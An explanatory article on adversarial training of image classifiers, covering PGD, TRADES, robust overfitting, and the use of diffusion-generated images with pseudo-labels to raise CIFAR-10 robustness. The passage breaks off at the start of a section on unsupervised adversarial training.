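# Generated training images and pseudo-labels in adversarial training

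## What is adversarial training, and why does it need so much data?

Adversarial training trains an image classifier to resist small, deliberately chosen changes to its input. It alters each training image, within a fixed limit, in whichever way most increases the current classifier's error, and then trains the classifier on the altered version. Ordinary training uses the images as they are. Adversarial training is about a decade old and still the leading approach. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) reports that the models that compete on RobustBench, the field's standard leaderboard, rely on it.

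Adversarial training needs more data than ordinary training. A set of photographs large enough to train a classifier to recognise cats and trucks well can be far too small to train it to do so robustly. Since 2021, researchers have made up much of the shortfall with generated images. They train a generative model on the existing dataset, sample new images from it, label them with an ordinary classifier, and train the robust classifier on both the real and the generated images.

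### Adversarial examples and budgets

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, trace the subject to two independent discoveries. Battista Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker could evade trained classifiers by adding a computed perturbation to the input. Christian Szegedy and colleagues found the same fragility in deep image classifiers and named the perturbed inputs adversarial examples. For a classifier $f$ and an image $x$ with true label $y$, an adversarial example is an image $x+\delta$ that $f$ does not label $y$, where the perturbation $\delta$ has size at most ε, the perturbation budget.

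The attacker's limit depends on how the size of a perturbation is measured. Most of the work in this area uses CIFAR-10, a dataset of 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the classifier receives 3,072 numbers. The ℓ∞ budget limits how much any single value can change. With ε = 8/255, each value can move up or down by as much as 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, so a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The ℓ2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, which is the square root of the summed squares of the changes. With ε = 128/255, the attacker can change one colour value by 128 steps, or change all 3,072 by about 2.3 steps each. Each budget allows some perturbations that the other forbids, since a 128-step change to one value exceeds the ℓ∞ limit, and changing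 every value by 8 steps gives an ℓ2 length of about 443 steps.

Both stand in for "too small for a person to care about", which nobody knows how to define exactly. They leave out rotations and other changes that a person would also ignore.

### The min-max objective and projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form that nearly everyone has used since:

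$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the classifier's weights and $L$ for its loss, the number that training reduces. The inner maximisation is an attack that finds the allowed perturbation with the highest loss for a given image and the current weights. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked images.

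For a deep network nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts from a random point within the budget and repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \eta\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)$$

First it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, keeping the weights fixed. For each of the 3,072 colour values, this gives the direction in which a slight change would raise the loss. Then it keeps only the signs of the gradient. The ℓ∞ budget lets each value change by up to ε regardless of how much the others change, so to a first approximation the loss rises most when every value moves a full step η in the direction that raises it, however weak the gradient there. Finally, the projection Π moves any value that is more than ε from the original back to the edge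 of the allowed range. Most implementations also clip values to the valid colour range.

With η = 2 and ε = 8, the random start might move the red value from 120 to 123. If the sign is positive for the next three steps, the value goes to 125, then 127, then 129, which the projection cuts back to 128. If the sign then flips because changes in the other pixels have altered the gradient, the value drops to 126. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven such steps per image. After the last one, training updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images and moves on to the next batch.

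Adversarial training updates the weights as if the perturbation were fixed. Danskin's theorem, a classical result, justifies this for smooth functions when the inner maximum is exact. Neither condition holds for these networks, as the inventors admit, and they defend the method by observing that the adversarial loss falls steadily in training. Their case for PGD as an attack is also empirical. They restarted it 100,000 times on single images and found many different local maxima with nearly the same loss. This suggests that better maxima are hard to reach by following gradients, though they may still exist. An approximate attack can only underestimate the worst case, so adversarial training comes with no guarantee, as Brau and colleagues stress.

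In 2017, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 produced a network with 87.3% clean accuracy (the share of unperturbed test images it classifies correctly) and 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. The same architecture reached 95.2% on clean images with ordinary training, so adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about eight points, and the network still misclassified more than half of the attacked images. Adversarial training also took more computing time, because each PGD step requires another forward and backward pass through the network.

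### TRADES

The gap between 95.2% and 87.3% raises the question whether one can choose how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error into two parts. One is the natural error, the share of images the classifier gets wrong without any attack. The other is the boundary error, the share it gets right but which lie within ε of its decision boundary, so that a perturbation can push them across. Their loss, TRADES, has a term for each:

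$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\big\|\,f_\theta(x')\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second penalises the classifier when an attack changes its predictions. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are, in this case the class probabilities for the clean and attacked images. Zhang and colleagues wrote the weight as 1/λ and left the choice of loss in the second term open. The usual version now has β and the KL divergence, as in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020).

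A larger β increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy, and the trade-off worsens as β grows. On CIFAR-10 with a small network (ResNet-18), Zhang and colleagues measured 91.31% clean accuracy and 26.53% accuracy under 20-step PGD at β = 0.1. At β = 1 the figures were 87.01% and 44.68%, a gain of about eighteen points in robustness for a loss of about four in clean accuracy. At β = 5 they were 81.72% and 50.64%, a further gain of only about six points for a further loss of about five.

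Some of this trade-off may be unavoidable, at least for some data. Zhang and colleagues give a toy example in which points lie on a line and their labels alternate in strips of width ε. A classifier that follows the strips makes no natural errors, but an attacker can always move a point into the neighbouring strip, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. Natural images are presumably different, since a picture of a cat is unlikely to be within 8/255 of a picture of a truck. The example therefore shows that accuracy and robustness can conflict, but not how much of the accuracy lost on CIFAR-10 is due to that conflict.

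The label $y$ appears only in the first term of the formula, so the second term can be computed on extra, unlabelled images.

### Measuring robustness

The robust accuracy of a classifier is the share of test images that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can compute this number for networks of useful size, because checking every perturbation exactly is NP-complete for the common kinds of network. In practice, researchers attack the test images and count how many are still classified correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a weak attack makes a defence look more robust than it is. Many early defences were overestimated this way. Zhang and colleagues list published CIFAR-10 defences whose accuracy fell to 0%, 5% or 9% when other researchers attacked them properly.

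AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, made evaluation more uniform by using a fixed set of different attacks that need no tuning by hand. An image counts as robust only if every attack fails on it. For defences whose robustness is real, accuracy is a few points lower under AutoAttack than under plain PGD. Zhang and colleagues reported 56.61% for their best TRADES model under 20-step PGD, while a chart in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) shows TRADES at 53.08% under AutoAttack. A gap of that size can reverse a ranking, so PGD and AutoAttack figures aren't directly comparable.

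RobustBench is a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. It excludes defences that use randomness or run an optimisation when they classify, because attacks tailored to such defences have often broken them and testing them fairly takes a lot of work.

### Why robustness takes more data: a theorem

In the 2017 experiments the network could fit the CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly even under attack, and then failed on attacked test images. This is a failure to generalise, and Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, asked whether it might be a plain shortage of examples. They studied a model simple enough for proofs. There are two equally likely classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and each is a round Gaussian cloud in $d$ dimensions. The clouds have their centres at $\theta^*$ and $-\theta^*$, where $\theta^*$ has length √d,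 so that a typical coordinate of it has size 1. The noise in each coordinate has standard deviation σ, at most a constant times $d^{1/4}$. In high dimensions a single coordinate is therefore nearly all noise, and the classes come apart only when one adds up many coordinates. The theorems are these (the constants $c$ differ from one to the next):

- For standard accuracy one labelled sample is enough. The linear classifier with weights $w = y\,x$ has, with high probability, an error of at most 1%.
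- For robust accuracy against ℓ∞ perturbations of size ε, the average of $y_i x_i$ over $n$ samples gives a classifier with robust error of at most 1%, with high probability, once $n \ge c\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$. This holds for ε between $\tfrac14 d^{-1/4}$ and $\tfrac14$; below that range one sample still does.
- No learning algorithm can do much better. With $\sigma = c\,d^{1/4}$ and a centre drawn at random from a standard Gaussian, any algorithm that sees $n \le c\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ samples has an expected robust error of at least $\tfrac12(1-\tfrac1d)$, practically what one gets by always giving the same answer.

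A rough calculation shows where the square root comes from. The average of $n$ samples is $\theta^*$ plus noise of about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ in each coordinate. On a fresh point, the part of the score that favours the right class is about $d$, and without an attacker the noise in the weights mostly cancels out across coordinates. An ℓ∞ attacker can shift every coordinate by ε against the sign of its weight. This lowers the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, where the noise can't cancel. With a single sample, each weight is about $\sigma \approx d^{1/4}$ in size, so the attacker removes about $\varepsilon\, d^{5/4}$, which for fixed ε outgrows $d$. To prevent this, $n$ must be large enough to bring $\varepsilon\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ down to a small constant, which takes $n$ of the order of $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$, or $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$.

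The proof of the lower bound starts with the best description of the two classes given the samples, which is a Gaussian around some vector $\bar z$ for the positive class and one around $-\bar z$ for the negative class. When samples are few, every coordinate of $\bar z$ is smaller than ε, so the attacker can subtract $\bar z$ from each positive point and add it to each negative one. Both Gaussians are then centered at the origin, and no classifier can tell them apart, regardless of the algorithm or computing power used.

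The theorem doesn't specify its constants, so it gives the rate at which the required number of images grows but not the number itself. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so the rate would imply about seven times as many samples at the same ε. The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) simplify the result to Ω(√d) samples by holding ε fixed and dropping the logarithm.

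More seriously, the rate depends on the data. Schmidt and colleagues also analysed a model in which every coordinate is either +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more samples for robustness, but a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to the nearer of the two values needs only one sample for any ε below 1, because rounding undoes the attack. A rounding layer also reduced the number of samples needed on MNIST, a dataset of almost black-and-white images of handwritten digits, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

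Their experiments on real images agree qualitatively with the theory. They trained networks on increasingly large subsets of three datasets, and reaching any given level of robust accuracy took significantly more images than reaching the same level of standard accuracy. The difference was clearest on SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographed house numbers, where standard accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. CIFAR-10 has too few images to show where robust accuracy would level off.

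### Robust overfitting

A second sign of the shortage appears within a single training run. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that during adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images peaks shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, then falls while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. They named this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried. In ordinary deep learning, by contrast, test accuracy usually holds steady or keeps improving with longer training, even after the network has memorised the training set. The table gives the paper's ℓ∞ results under PGD, converted from error rates.

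| Dataset | Budget ε | Best robust accuracy (%) | Final robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 |

The "best" column slightly overstates performance because it takes the highest value seen on the test set itself, but not by enough to explain the drop. Early stopping also accounts for some apparent progress. When Rice and colleagues stopped plain PGD training at its peak, its robust error was 43.2%, about the same as the 43.4% that TRADES had reported under the same attack. When they trained TRADES to the end, its error rose to 50.6%.

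They then tested the usual remedies for overfitting. Gentler learning-rate schedules gave smoother curves that still turned downward, and changing the size of the network did not remove the effect. Penalizing large weights did no better than stopping training early, and neither did two popular ways of varying the training images (masking out a patch and blending two images into one). Only training with additional unlabelled images beat early stopping, and only at some points of a rather unstable run.

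Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) later measured this effect with AutoAttack in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*. They trained a WRN-28-10, a widely used 28-layer convolutional network, on only the CIFAR-10 training images for 400 epochs (passes through the data). They chose the best epoch using held-out validation images, a less generous method than the earlier table's. Robust accuracy was 54.57% at that epoch, the 86th, and fell to 44.89% by the last. Clean accuracy fell only about two points, from 84.41% to 82.18%, so the network mostly lost robustness. Doubling the training to 800 epochs without adding images did not improve robust accuracy, which was 53.13% at the best epoch and 44.58% at the last.

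Why this happens is still disputed, and a small dataset is only the most widely held explanation. Shi, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, prove that there are large networks that fit their attacked training images almost perfectly and still generalise robustly, provided the classes are well separated and the data and the budget meet certain conditions. Such a close fit therefore doesn't by itself make a network fail on new images. However, their proof constructs these networks, and training on 50,000 images evidently produces different ones.

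### Where more images could come from

Researchers can collect more images or generate them with a generative model, which learns from a set of examples to produce new samples that look as if they came from the same source. The most important kind here is the diffusion model. During training, random noise is added to real images, in amounts ranging from a trace to enough to hide the picture completely, and a network learns to remove it. To generate a new image, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step until a clean image remains. DDPM (2020) established the method, and EDM (2022) improved image quality and cut the number of steps to about 20 on CIFAR-10.

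The usual score for such models is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. To compute it, one passes the generated and real images through a fixed recognition network called Inception, summarises each set of internal features by its mean and covariance, and measures the distance between the two summaries. A lower score is better. Wang and colleagues cite 3.17 for DDPM and 1.97 for EDM on CIFAR-10, though they could not tell the two models' pictures apart by eye. When they cut EDM's sampling to five steps, its FID rose above 35. FID does not detect copying, so a model that merely reproduced its training images would score very well but add nothing to the dataset.

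Gowal and colleagues describe a common belief in 2020 that generated images lacked diversity and could not train a better classifier than the original images could. Extra real images did help. For CIFAR-10 they came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a huge set of small web pictures that its makers have since withdrawn because some were offensive. Without outside data, the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack rose from 44.04% for the model of Mądry and colleagues to a little over 53% with TRADES or early stopping, and then to about 57% with careful tuning. The best model of 2020 reached 65.87% with the extra real images and 57.14% without them.

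## How are generated images and pseudo-labels put into adversarial training?

In 2020, the best network trained on CIFAR-10 with extra real images had nearly nine points higher robust accuracy than the same network trained without them. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (March 2021) tried to close that gap using only the 50,000 images in the standard training set. They used generated images and also covered other ways of varying the training images. Later that year, the same researchers published a separate paper on generated images (Gowal and colleagues, 2021), which describes the method most fully.

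### The three steps

The first step is to train two models on the same 50,000 images, without adversarial examples. One is a generative model, here a DDPM, and the other is a classifier, a WRN-28-10 that labels 95.68% of the clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The DDPM is unconditional (it takes no class as input), so the images it generates have no labels.

In the second step, the researchers build the generated dataset by sampling images from the DDPM and using the standard classifier's prediction for each image as its pseudo-label. They continue until each of the ten classes has 100,000 images, for a total of one million, twenty times as many as in the real training set.

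The third step trains a new network, the robust classifier, on both sets. Gowal and colleagues write its objective as

$$\min_{\theta}\;\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{train}}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\hat D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,f_{\text{NR}}(x)\big)\Big]$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $f_\theta$ is the robust classifier and θ its weights.
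- $D_{\text{train}}$ is the real training set, in which each image $x$ has a true label $y$.
- $\hat D$ is the distribution of images that the generative model produces.
- $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations δ, here those that change no colour value by more than 8/255.
- $L$ is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the label.
- $f_{\text{NR}}$ is the standard classifier (NR for "non-robust"), and $f_{\text{NR}}(x)$ is the pseudo-label.
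- α, the real-data share, lies between 0 and 1.

Each half applies the min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues to one of the two sets. In the second half, the standard classifier labels the clean image $x$ rather than the attacked image $x+\delta$, so an attack on the robust classifier can't change the pseudo-label.

With α = 1, the second half disappears, leaving ordinary adversarial training on real images. With α = 0, the robust classifier trains on generated images only. The real images then affect it only indirectly, through the generative model and the standard classifier, which were trained on them.

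The recipe counts as using no outside data only if both of those models were trained only on the training set. Images from a DDPM trained on a larger dataset would carry some information from outside the training set. Rebuffi and colleagues used a published DDPM and confirmed with its creators that it had been trained only on the CIFAR-10 training images.

### One training step with numbers

Rebuffi and colleagues used α = 0.3 unless they stated otherwise, which means three real images for every seven generated ones. With a batch size of 1,024, one training step then goes like this:

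1. Draw 307 real images with their true labels and 717 generated images with their pseudo-labels.
2. Run all 1,024 through the current classifier and record its class probabilities for the clean images.
3. Add a random perturbation within the budget to every image, then improve it in 10 PGD steps, which here increase the KL divergence between the clean and the perturbed predictions.
4. For each image, add the cross-entropy between the clean prediction and the label to β times the KL divergence at the final perturbation.
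5. Average this sum over the 1,024 images and update the weights to lower it.
6. Move a second, averaged copy of the weights slightly towards the new ones.

The random start in item 3 is necessary because the KL divergence is at its minimum, zero, when the two images are identical. The gradient there is also zero, so an attack that started at the clean image would never move.

Averaging over the batch in item 5 gives the real images a total weight of 307/1,024 and the generated ones 717/1,024, which are the formula's α and 1 − α up to rounding. Item 3 takes almost all the computing time, and Rebuffi and colleagues put the total computation at roughly ten times that of ordinary training. Generated images don't add computation to a step, because the batch stays the same size.

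Adding generated images changes how often the network trains on the same picture. Gowal and colleagues train for 400 "CIFAR-10-equivalent" epochs of 50,000 images each, real or generated, which comes to 20 million images, or about 19,500 steps. At α = 0.3, each real image is used about 120 times and each generated one about 14 times. In a run of the same length on real images alone, each would be used 400 times.

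### The role of the label under TRADES

The procedure above differs from the published formula in one respect. In the formula, the attack looks for the perturbation that most lowers the probability of the label, so the pseudo-label is part of the attack. The experiments use TRADES, in which the attack compares the classifier's predictions with each other and ignores the label. Written out for mixed data, the TRADES objective is

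$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{train}}}\big[L(f_\theta(x),y)\big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\hat D}\big[L(f_\theta(x),f_{\text{NR}}(x))\big]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{mix}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\big\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

where "mix" means a real image with probability α and a generated one otherwise. As in the original loss, only the clean terms contain labels.

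The difference matters when a pseudo-label is wrong. Suppose the DDPM generates a cat and the standard classifier labels it "dog". The published formula trains the robust classifier to predict "dog" for the image and everything within 8/255 of it. In TRADES, the clean term still trains it to predict "dog" for the image itself, but the robustness term only trains it to make the same prediction for the image and its surroundings. If the classifier has learned enough about cats to predict "cat" despite the label, the robustness term reinforces that prediction. The protection is partial, because a classifier that learns the wrong label will also apply it to the surroundings.

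Wrong pseudo-labels are probably uncommon. The standard classifier gets 4.3% of real test images wrong. If its error rate were the same on generated images, about 31 of the 717 in each batch would be mislabeled. Nobody can measure the actual rate directly, because generated images have no true labels.

In 2019, before this labelling method was used on generated images, researchers applied it to 500,000 real images from 80 Million Tiny Images. A standard classifier supplied the labels, and the training loss was TRADES. Rebuffi and colleagues kept this procedure but replaced the real images with generated ones.

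### Storage, weight averaging and schedule

For efficiency, Gowal and colleagues generate all the images before training instead of producing new ones for every batch, since a DDPM needs many denoising steps per image. DeepMind, where the researchers worked, published sets of a million generated images for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, each stored as one array of images and one of labels. A million CIFAR-sized images take up about 3 gigabytes before compression, at one byte per colour value. Anyone who uses these files can skip the first two steps of the recipe.

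The averaged copy of the weights, θ′, follows the rule

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

after each training step, with τ = 0.995. It amounts to an average over roughly the last 200 steps, or four epochs, and it is the copy that the researchers test. Averaging smooths out the fluctuations between one step and the next.

Rebuffi and colleagues found that weight averaging works much better without robust overfitting. When they trained on only the original images, the networks became less robust late in training, and including their weights made the average less robust too. Adding real images from 80 Million Tiny Images removed this decline, and averaging then raised robust accuracy further. When they instead tried images from three generative models, only those from the DDPM stopped the decline. Part of the gain from generated images may therefore come from making weight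 averaging more effective.

The learning rate follows a cosine schedule. It starts at 0.4, falls slowly at first, reaches 0.2 midway and then gradually approaches zero. Training for the 400 epochs on 32 Google TPU v3 cores takes about two and a half hours for a WRN-28-10 and six hours for a WRN-70-16, a much larger network with 267 million weights.

### The first report and its loose ends

Rebuffi and colleagues also tested CutMix, which pastes a rectangular patch from one training image onto another. Rice and colleagues had found that similar techniques did no better than early stopping. Combined with weight averaging, however, CutMix raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 from 54.44% to 57.50% without generated images. DDPM images raised it to 60.73%, and adding CutMix to them gave no further improvement. In the larger WRN-70-16, using both gave 64.20%, compared with 63.58% for DDPM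 images alone. Rebuffi and colleagues conclude that a network needs enough capacity to benefit from both.

The report later became two conference papers, and Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) had already presented the part on generated images at a workshop, in *Doing More with Less*. The versions differ in some details. In the first report, the researchers sampled five million images, kept the 100,000 per class that the standard classifier scored highest, and trained for 800 epochs. In the final paper, they used DDPM images without this selection and trained for 400 epochs. In the first report, selection raised the FID from 3.28 for the DDPM itself to 6.84 for the selected set, presumably because the classifier is most confident about typical images, so selection removes unusual ones.

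Yet both papers report the same results for networks trained on DDPM images alone: 85.97% clean and 60.73% robust accuracy for the WRN-28-10, and 86.94% and 63.58% for the WRN-70-16. Separate training runs would hardly match to a hundredth of a point on all four figures, since the WRN-28-10's robust accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 0.39 points over ten runs on real images. The figures therefore probably come from the same networks, and the papers leave it unclear whether those networks were trained for 400 or 800 epochs, and whether the images were selected. As a result, the papers can't show whether selecting images helps, though this doesn't cast doubt on the gain itself.

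### Proxy distributions

Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), mostly at Princeton, independently developed nearly the same method in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*. They call the generative model's output a proxy distribution, an approximation to the real data that is easier to sample from. Alongside their experiments, they prove a limit on how much robustness can change between generated and real images.

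Their objective has the same form as that of Gowal and colleagues, where γ is the weight on real data in the loss. They fill each batch with equal numbers of real and synthetic images and set γ = 0.4, so a synthetic image has one and a half times the weight of a real one. The network processes one synthetic image for every real one, so training takes twice as long as on real images alone, however many images the generative model has produced.

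With DDPM images, a ResNet-18 reached 55.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 48.7% for TRADES without them. A WRN-34-10 reached 60.6%, against 53.1%. The 53.1% baseline is identical to the published AutoAttack result for TRADES from 2019, so Sehwag and colleagues probably didn't retrain that network with their own settings. If they didn't, the 7.5-point gain also includes any other improvements in training since 2019. The DeepMind comparison is cleaner because the researchers retrained the WRN-28-10 on real images themselves, and the gain there was 6.29 points.

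Sehwag and colleagues say their training follows Mądry and colleagues rather than TRADES, so the attack uses the label. Their result was still within a fifth of a point of DeepMind's WRN-28-10, though their network was somewhat larger. This suggests that the gain doesn't depend on keeping the pseudo-label out of the attack, at least when the labels are mostly right. The evidence is only indirect, because the two groups also mixed the images differently.

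### Results on CIFAR-10

The table shows the robust accuracy (%) that Gowal and colleagues report for networks trained with and without DDPM images, against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to ε = 8/255. They took the lower of two results, one from AutoAttack and one from combining its strongest parts with another attack, MultiTargeted. For the networks in the last column, AutoAttack alone gives accuracies at most 0.13 percentage points higher.

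| Network | Real images only | With 1 million generated | With 100 million generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.64 | – | 58.50 |
| WRN-28-10 | 54.44 | 60.73 | 63.38 |
| WRN-70-16 | 57.14 | 63.58 | 66.10 |

The best result, 66.10%, was almost nine points above the previous record without outside data, 57.14%. The WRN-70-16's clean accuracy also rose, from 85.29% to 88.74%. The ResNet-18 in the last column beats the previous record too, with about 11 million weights, one twenty-fourth as many as the network that set it.

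The gain in the last column comes partly from longer training, because its networks trained for 2,000 epochs, five times as long as those in the previous column. Each network saw 100 million images in total over those epochs, so it saw each generated image at most about once on average. We can't tell from the table how much of the extra two and a half points comes from new images and how much from longer training.

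Real images were still more useful per image. Rebuffi and colleagues trained the same two wide networks with 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images and measured 63.05% and 65.88%. With a million generated images instead, both networks scored about 2.3 points lower. With 100 million, both scored slightly higher than with the real images, though the larger network fell just short of the 66.56% it had reached with extra real images and CutMix.

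The method also helped on two other datasets of small images. In 2021, a million DDPM images raised robust accuracy from 30.03% to 33.49% on CIFAR-100 and from 56.83% to 60.90% on SVHN. In 2023, Wang and colleagues reached higher robust accuracy using images from the newer EDM model, with 70.69% on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100.

### Checks against gradient masking

A jump this large could also be a measurement error caused by gradient masking. The network's loss can become so flat or so jagged around each image that its gradient no longer points the attack toward perturbations that fool the network. PGD then fails even though such perturbations exist.

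Rebuffi and colleagues looked for signs of masked gradients in several ways. They ran the four attacks in AutoAttack in sequence, each on the images the network still classified correctly. For the WRN-70-16 trained with a million DDPM images, accuracy fell from 86.94% to 65.95% under the first attack and to 63.62% under the second, and the last two did not lower it further. The final attack, Square, is a black-box attack that uses only the network's outputs, not its gradients. If masked gradients had caused the earlier attacks to miss many adversarial perturbations, Square should have found some of them. Gowal and colleagues repeated the sequence on the network trained with 100 million images, and again Square found no further adversarial examples.

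Rebuffi and colleagues ran two further tests on slightly older networks. In the first, they raised the budget step by step to 64/255, at which each colour value can move by up to a quarter of its range. Robust accuracy fell steadily, as it should when gradients are informative. In the second, they ran the attack for between 5 and 1,000 steps, and the measured accuracy stopped changing after about 50. When a network masks its gradients, accuracy often stays high at budgets where no classifier could be right, or keeps dropping as the attack gets more steps.

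They also plotted the loss around two test images and found smooth surfaces, though they admit that such plots are hard to interpret. None of these tests proves that the networks are robust. DeepMind has published the trained networks, including through RobustBench, so anyone with a stronger attack can try it on them.

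## Why can a classifier that is not robust supply the labels?

The standard classifier in this recipe labels about 96% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but its accuracy falls to nearly zero under attack. Yet a network trained on its labels can classify more than 60% of the test images correctly under the same attack.

A standard classifier can supply the labels because the researchers run it only on unattacked images, where it is accurate. It is unreliable on perturbed images $x+\delta$, but its answers on those never enter the training data. A pseudo-label is one of ten class names, so it carries no information about how the classifier behaves near the image. The new network's robustness comes from the inner maximisation, which finds the worst perturbation near each image so that the network can be trained to give the same label there.

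Pseudo-labels alone gave no robustness in a control experiment from 2019. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues gave pseudo-labels to 500,000 extra images and used them for both ordinary and adversarial training. The ordinarily trained network reached 96.4% accuracy on clean images and 0% under a PGD attack with ε = 8/255. The adversarially trained network reached 89.7% and 62.5%.

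A robust classifier would make a worse labeller. Adversarial training on the real CIFAR-10 images gives a clean accuracy of around 85%, so the resulting classifier would mislabel more than three times as many clean images as the standard one.

The labeller's lack of robustness could still do harm if the generative model happened to produce an adversarial example for it. Suppose a generated image lies within 8/255 of a realistic cat, and the standard classifier labels the cat correctly but the generated image "dog". Adversarial training would then push the model towards both answers in the region where the two images' neighbourhoods overlap. Gowal and colleagues assume this doesn't happen in their proof that generated images can, in principle, replace real ones. They argue that it rarely happens in practice, because even strong attacks that see only a classifier's outputs need thousands of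 queries to find an adversarial example, and random sampling doesn't search for one. Their proof also assumes that the labeller is right on every realistic image. No actual labeller is, so experiments are needed to measure how much its mistakes matter.

### Robust self-training on real images

The labelling method is older than its use on generated images. In May and June 2019, four groups independently proposed adversarial training with unlabelled images. Schmidt and colleagues had shown the year before that robust training can require many more examples than standard training, and unlabelled images were an almost free alternative to expensive labelled ones.

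Carmon and colleagues built on self-training, one of the oldest methods for learning from a mixture of labelled and unlabelled data. One trains a classifier on the labelled examples, uses it to label the rest, and then trains again on everything. In their version, robust self-training, the two rounds of training differ:

1. Train an intermediate classifier on the labelled images in the ordinary way.
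2. Use it to assign a pseudo-label $\tilde y_i$ to each unlabelled image $\tilde x_i$.
3. Train the final classifier with a robust loss, for which they used TRADES, on both sets:

$$\min_\theta\;\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_{\text{robust}}(\theta,x_i,y_i)+w\sum_{i=1}^{\tilde n} L_{\text{robust}}(\theta,\tilde x_i,\tilde y_i)$$

The weight $w$ lets the labelled images count for more, since their labels are more reliable and the images may be closer to the task. The later recipe sets the same balance with the real-data share α, which corresponds to $n/(n+w\tilde n)$.

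The unlabelled images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, whose makers searched the web for 75,062 words and collected the results without checking them. CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled subset of that dataset, so the rest was a natural place to look for similar images, although most of it shows things outside the ten classes. To find relevant images, Carmon and colleagues trained a classifier with eleven outputs, one for each CIFAR-10 class and one for "none of these". They kept the 50,000 highest-scoring images per class and excluded any that closely resembled a test image.

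With these 500,000 images, a WRN-28-10 reached 62.5% accuracy under the strongest attack tried, compared with 55.4% for the published TRADES network. Both figures are for PGD, not AutoAttack. Clean accuracy also rose, from 84.9% to 89.7%. The first 100,000 images brought roughly half of the gain. Robustness still improved noticeably when half of the added images were random pictures from the collection.

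These results don't separate the value of the images from the value of their labels, because the mined images have no true labels. SVHN allows a direct comparison because it includes 531,000 extra images labeled by people. Carmon and colleagues replaced those labels with pseudo-labels for training, then repeated the training with the true labels. The accuracies are under PGD with ε = 4/255.

| Training images | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
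|---|---|---|
| 73,000 labelled | 94.7 | 75.3 |
| The same, plus 531,000 with pseudo-labels | 97.1 | 86.0 |
| The same, plus 531,000 with true labels | 97.5 | 86.4 |

Pseudo-labels gave a gain of 10.7 points, compared with 11.1 for true labels. House numbers are a favourable case, though, because even a modest classifier labels most of them correctly.

The best CIFAR-10 results of the next two years relied on images from 80 Million Tiny Images, although its creators withdrew the dataset during that time. It contained offensive images and derogatory category names. Gowal and colleagues published their generated images partly so that other researchers would not need the dataset.

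### Unsupervised adversarial training

Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, reached nearly the same method from a different starting point. They bound the robust error by two terms, much like the split behind TRADES:

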